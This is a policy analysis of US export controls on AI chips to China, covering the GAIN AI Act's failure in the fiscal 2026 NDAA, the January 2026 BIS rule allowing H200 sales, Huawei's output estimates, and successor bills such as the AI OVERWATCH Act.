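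Production estimates for 2026 mostly support IFP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would have just under 4% of the processing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates.

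Epoch compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, while IFP compared China with all US companies. The two can be brought roughly into line by using IFP's own assumptions:

- Nvidia accounts for about 63% of American output, so Huawei's share of the American total is 3.8% × 0.63, or 2.4%.
- Other Chinese designers add half as much again, which brings China to about 3.6%.

IFP's range of 1 to 2% for 2026 was probably too low, but its conclusion does not depend on the difference. Other forecasters also underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei made about that many. The Council had calculated that even this would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

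Huawei also appears to have enough customers but too few parts. It expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and the price of its 950PR chip has reportedly risen by about 20%. At its September conference, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. Huawei would therefore probably not have lost a sale if Nvidia had sold an extra chip in China.

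The long-term effect is much less clear. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and software, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access. The critics had warned about this kind of shift. Steady competition from Nvidia might also have kept Huawei's prices down and left it with less money to invest.

But American controls were only part of the reason Nvidia was absent. The United States had licensed H200 sales by then, and Tom's Hardware reported in May that none had shipped. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of chips in one quarter, not far below the $3 billion quarterly average implied by Huawei's forecast. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that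 Nvidia then stopped shipping and left Chinese data centers out of its next revenue forecast. One quarter is too short to show how lasting competition would affect Huawei.

Sacks's worry about other countries is also still hard to test. Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). For now it has few chips to spare for them. Epoch expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Smuggling in ten times China's entire domestic supply of that memory in 2028 would raise the figure to only about 11%.

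### Would the bill have slowed exports to allies?

Nvidia warned of restrictions worldwide, and CSIS expected license paperwork to delay deliveries to both American and foreign customers. Supporters could point to the exemption for trusted United States persons in H.R. 5885 as evidence that the bill would speed up exports. The two sides were describing different versions of the bill. The September Senate version added license requirements for some friendly countries and did not include the exemption.

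The House exemption could have covered much of the trade. CNAS notes that most chip exports involve American companies building data centers abroad, and the exemption was written for those companies. But a company in India or the Gulf that wanted to own its chips would have gained nothing from it. Huawei might hope to win those customers, so the exemption answers only part of Sacks's objection.

According to CSIS, the Diffusion Rule was meant to keep at least half of American companies' AI chip production for domestic users. H.R. 5885 also used a threshold of one half, but applied it only to the computing power of companies that wanted the exemption.

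The bill could also have affected allies indirectly. If fewer chips went to China, more would be left for everyone else. But the backlog certification counted only American orders, so a chipmaker that was short of supply and still wanted to sell to China would have had a reason to fill American orders before German or Japanese ones, even though neither text required it. How often that would have happened depends on how much the chipmaker valued its Chinese sales. It is also unknown how long any licensing delay would have been, because BIS never processed an application under the bill.

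## What Congress did with the bill, September 2025 to December 2026

### The Senate adds the bill to its NDAA

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for decades, so members try to attach bills to it that might never get their own vote. Banks and Warren did this with the GAIN AI Act in September 2025. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put their text in his manager's amendment, a package of mostly uncontroversial changes that the Senate adopts together.

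Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the third-ranking Senate Republican, endorsed the bill on September 11, according to *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift*, a National Review article that Senator Jim Banks's office republished in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation had sent its letter to Senate leaders two days earlier.

By late September, David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to take the bill out. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the administration feared the bill would conflict with the deals it had just made for chip sales to China and with its plan to sell American chips around the world.

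Sacks did not succeed in the Senate, which passed its NDAA 77 to 20 on October 9 with the GAIN AI Act included. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calling this a major win. But senators voted on the whole defense bill and never took a recorded vote on the GAIN AI Act alone.

### Why passing the Senate was not enough

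The House and Senate each write their own NDAA. Negotiators from both chambers then agree on a single text, which both must pass before it goes to the president. If a provision appears in only one version, the negotiators can keep it or drop it.

The House passed its NDAA in early September without the GAIN AI Act, although John Moolenaar had proposed adding it. He introduced H.R. 5885 at the end of October, about seven weeks after the House had finished its version. The bill could still give the negotiators a more carefully drafted text to work from, and the letter to congressional leaders in the last week of October urged them to keep the provision. But the House had not voted for the provision, so its negotiators had no House position to defend.

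In November, the White House lobbied Congress to leave the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill, and the final text did not contain it. The House passed the bill 312 to 112 on December 10, as PLANADVISER's *Trump Signs $900B Defense Bill Limiting Investments in Chinese Tech* reports. The Senate passed it on December 17, and Trump signed it the next day.

The Senate's tally was again 77 to 20, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). The NDAA got the same number of votes with the GAIN AI Act and without it, so neither vote is strong evidence of how many senators wanted the act. Congress used the final NDAA against China in other ways, such as restricting American investment in China's technology and defense sectors.

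### Who was responsible for the removal

The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) says the White House reportedly opposed the provision after Nvidia protested. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, says Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to strip the measure.

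Banks made the same accusation directly to Jensen Huang at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked how Huang could now say he supported it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Nvidia and Sacks both opposed the bill openly, but it is hard to tell how much their lobbying mattered. The negotiators worked in private, and neither chamber voted separately on dropping the bill. The House had never passed the provision, so the negotiators could have dropped it without much pressure from anyone. The press accounts are plausible, but they do not establish who made the decision or why.

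### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, two days before the House voted on the final NDAA, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the US government received a 25% share, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data center company Introl. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026.

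Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B30A does not, because its TPP is expected to be 30,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fall just under the limits.

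To get this more favorable review, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, taking normal lead times into account;
- making the chips will not divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States;
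- the buyer will screen its own customers to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips' specifications before they leave.

The laboratory requirement helps explain how the government could collect its share. The rule covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips shipped to China from other countries, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that on January 14, Trump imposed a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips that do not help build up the American technology supply chain. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but an import duty on chips passing through the country raises about the same revenue.

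Introl estimated that the 50% cap would allow China to buy about 900,000 chips, which implies about 1.8 million shipped for American use. IFP had expected China to buy 2 million or more in a year without a limit, so the cap would allow less than half of that. Introl also said that 900,000 chips was twice China's entire domestic production for 2026. That now looks wrong, because Epoch expects Huawei alone to produce about as much processing power as 900,000 H200s. American customers have largely moved on to newer chips, so the number China can buy under the cap will probably not rise much.

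### How the rule compares with the GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks's office took some credit for the rule, writing in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that it incorporated the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act.

This is fair as far as the certifications go, because the conditions on American orders and factory capacity closely resemble the bill's, and the allowance for normal lead times resembles the House text. The rule is stricter in one respect, because BIS's explanation of it refers to American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips. An overdue Blackwell order could therefore count against an H200 sale without anyone having to decide whether the two chips are "comparable".

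But the rule does not give Americans a right of first refusal. An exporter does not have to announce a planned sale, offer Americans the chips on the same terms, or charge foreign buyers at least as much as Americans. In the earlier example, the startup that wanted 2,000 of the chips bound for China would not hear about the sale. It could affect the outcome only if it had already ordered chips or happened to order them in time.

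Under the rule, an exporter without the certification faces a presumption of denial, whereas the bill would have required BIS to refuse the license. BIS can also rewrite the rule without asking Congress, and it issued the rule without first inviting public comment.

Critics of chip sales thought the rule was far too weak. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cites the analyst Chris McGuire, who favored banning all AI chip exports to China. He argued that the rule's safeguards would not stop China's AI industry from catching up or the Chinese military from using the chips.

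### What happened to H200 sales

The H200 sold poorly in China at first. When BIS published the rule in January, Sacks was saying that China was rejecting the chip, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). The government granted licenses in May. H200 sales in China still brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

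Sales then picked up to $2.4 billion in the quarter that Nvidia reported in November, but by then it had stopped shipping.

BIS issued licenses even though CNAS doubted that any company could honestly make the supply certification during a shortage. One possible reason is that Nvidia could sell H200s already in stock without taking factory capacity from other customers. BIS may also have interpreted its conditions loosely. In either case, Beijing's restrictions and weak Chinese demand probably limited sales more than the American supply conditions did.

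### The bills that replaced it

The GAIN AI Act still exists as two standalone bills, S. 3150 and H.R. 5885, but neither has become law. By the summer of 2026, its main sponsors were focusing on other bills.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is the closest thing to a successor. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, with Warren and Cotton among the cosponsors. The legislative database LegiPlex, in *US Federal Senate Bill SB4456* (2026), lists both GAIN AI bills as earlier filings of the Senate version, but the new bill would temporarily ban sales of the most powerful chips and let Congress review sales of the rest, rather than give American buyers first claim.

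The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the text as Banks introduced it, covers chips that meet the same TPP, density and bandwidth thresholds as the GAIN AI Act. At least 30 days before approving a license to sell any of them to a country of concern, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees the application, with the quantity and the buyer's name. It would also have to certify that the sale:

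- would not help the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
- would not reduce the availability of such chips, or of parts such as high-bandwidth memory, for Americans;
- would not harm the American lead over that country in total installed computing power;
- would not harm US national security.

A stricter category covers chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same threshold as in the January rule. It also covers any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that exceeds the ordinary export thresholds, which are much lower. Because of this second provision, Nvidia could not avoid the category by designing a new chip for China just below 21,000, as it designed the H20 to stay under earlier limits.

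As introduced, the bill would also have canceled all existing licenses for covered chips, including those for the H200. Commerce would then have had to refuse every new application until two weeks after it gave Congress a national AI strategy. The version in the NDAA may be milder.

The Chip Security Act, which Cotton leads in the Senate, deals with smuggling. It would require a way to track the location of advanced chips and would make exporters report any that were diverted or tampered with. The bill concerns where chips go after a sale, whereas a right of first refusal affects who can buy them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

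The MATCH Act, led in the Senate by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, would have the Commerce and State departments press allies to stop their companies from supplying chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversary countries. If an ally did not act, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. The bill aims to stop China from making more chips itself, so giving American buyers priority would not affect this trade. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines.

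### How much of the GAIN AI Act survives

Like the GAIN AI Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to protect American supply, but it does not include the right of first refusal. Banks's office says the version in the Senate NDAA would require Commerce, rather than the chipmaker, to certify that a sale would not undermine US supply or divert global factory capacity. As introduced, the Senate bill also kept the category of "trusted United States person" from H.R. 5885.

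| | GAIN AI Act (H.R. 5885) | January 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act (Senate bill as introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of first refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Who certifies American supply | The chipmaker | The exporter | The Commerce Department |
| Limit on quantity | None | 50% of the number shipped for US use | No fixed number, but the US lead in computing power must not suffer |
| Strongest chips | BIS may approve sales once the chipmaker certifies that American demand is met | Presumption of denial | Temporary ban |
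| Status in early December 2026 | Not law | In force | Not law; leaders have agreed to put a revised version in the NDAA |

IFP does not appear to have publicly endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act or the MATCH Act, though it mentioned the Chip Security Act favorably in October 2025.

The policies in the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act are closer to IFP's than the GAIN AI Act was. IFP recommended stopping sales to China of an important class of lithography machine, and the MATCH Act targets that kind of trade. The AI OVERWATCH Act's test of installed computing power resembles the comparison in IFP's reports, although IFP counted the computing power each country would add in a year and the bill counts the total. Commerce would find it hard to certify unrestricted H200 sales, which by IFP's estimates would erase most of the American lead in new computing power.

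### The fiscal 2027 NDAA

In July 2026, Wicker included all three bills in his manager's amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished, this version shortened the ban on chips like Nvidia's Blackwells from two years to 18 months. The administration had not yet taken a public position on the bills.

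The NDAA then stalled when Senate Democrats voted against opening debate because they objected to the Iran war and to the cost of the package. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Industry groups used the delay to campaign against the bills. In September, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter to congressional leaders arguing that the Chip Security Act would make foreign customers distrust American products. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition, according to Axios reporting cited by Roll Call.

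Pressure on Nvidia grew in the fall as lawmakers investigated the smuggling of its chips. At the December 3 hearing, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Senators also questioned him about allegations concerning his relationship with a former executive of an Nvidia customer in Singapore. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes the former executive as suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence.

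Tim Scott of South Carolina chairs the committee, which handles export controls in the Senate, so his support matters to the NDAA. On the day of the hearing, he backed adding the three bills to it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he had "signaled his support" for the first time. Faisal goes further, writing that Scott signed off on the bills, that his was the last approval needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

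The three bills are in a much stronger position than the GAIN AI Act was in December 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved versions of all three, so this time the proposals do not come only from the Senate.

Negotiators have already softened some provisions. Under the MATCH Act, companies such as ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned this work. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. The AI OVERWATCH Act would still block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licenses for other advanced chips. It now also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.

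As of December 5, 2026, none of this is law. Bloomberg expected the negotiators to release the final text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and Trump would have to sign it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these bills not passed by then will lapse, including the two standalone versions of the GAIN AI Act.
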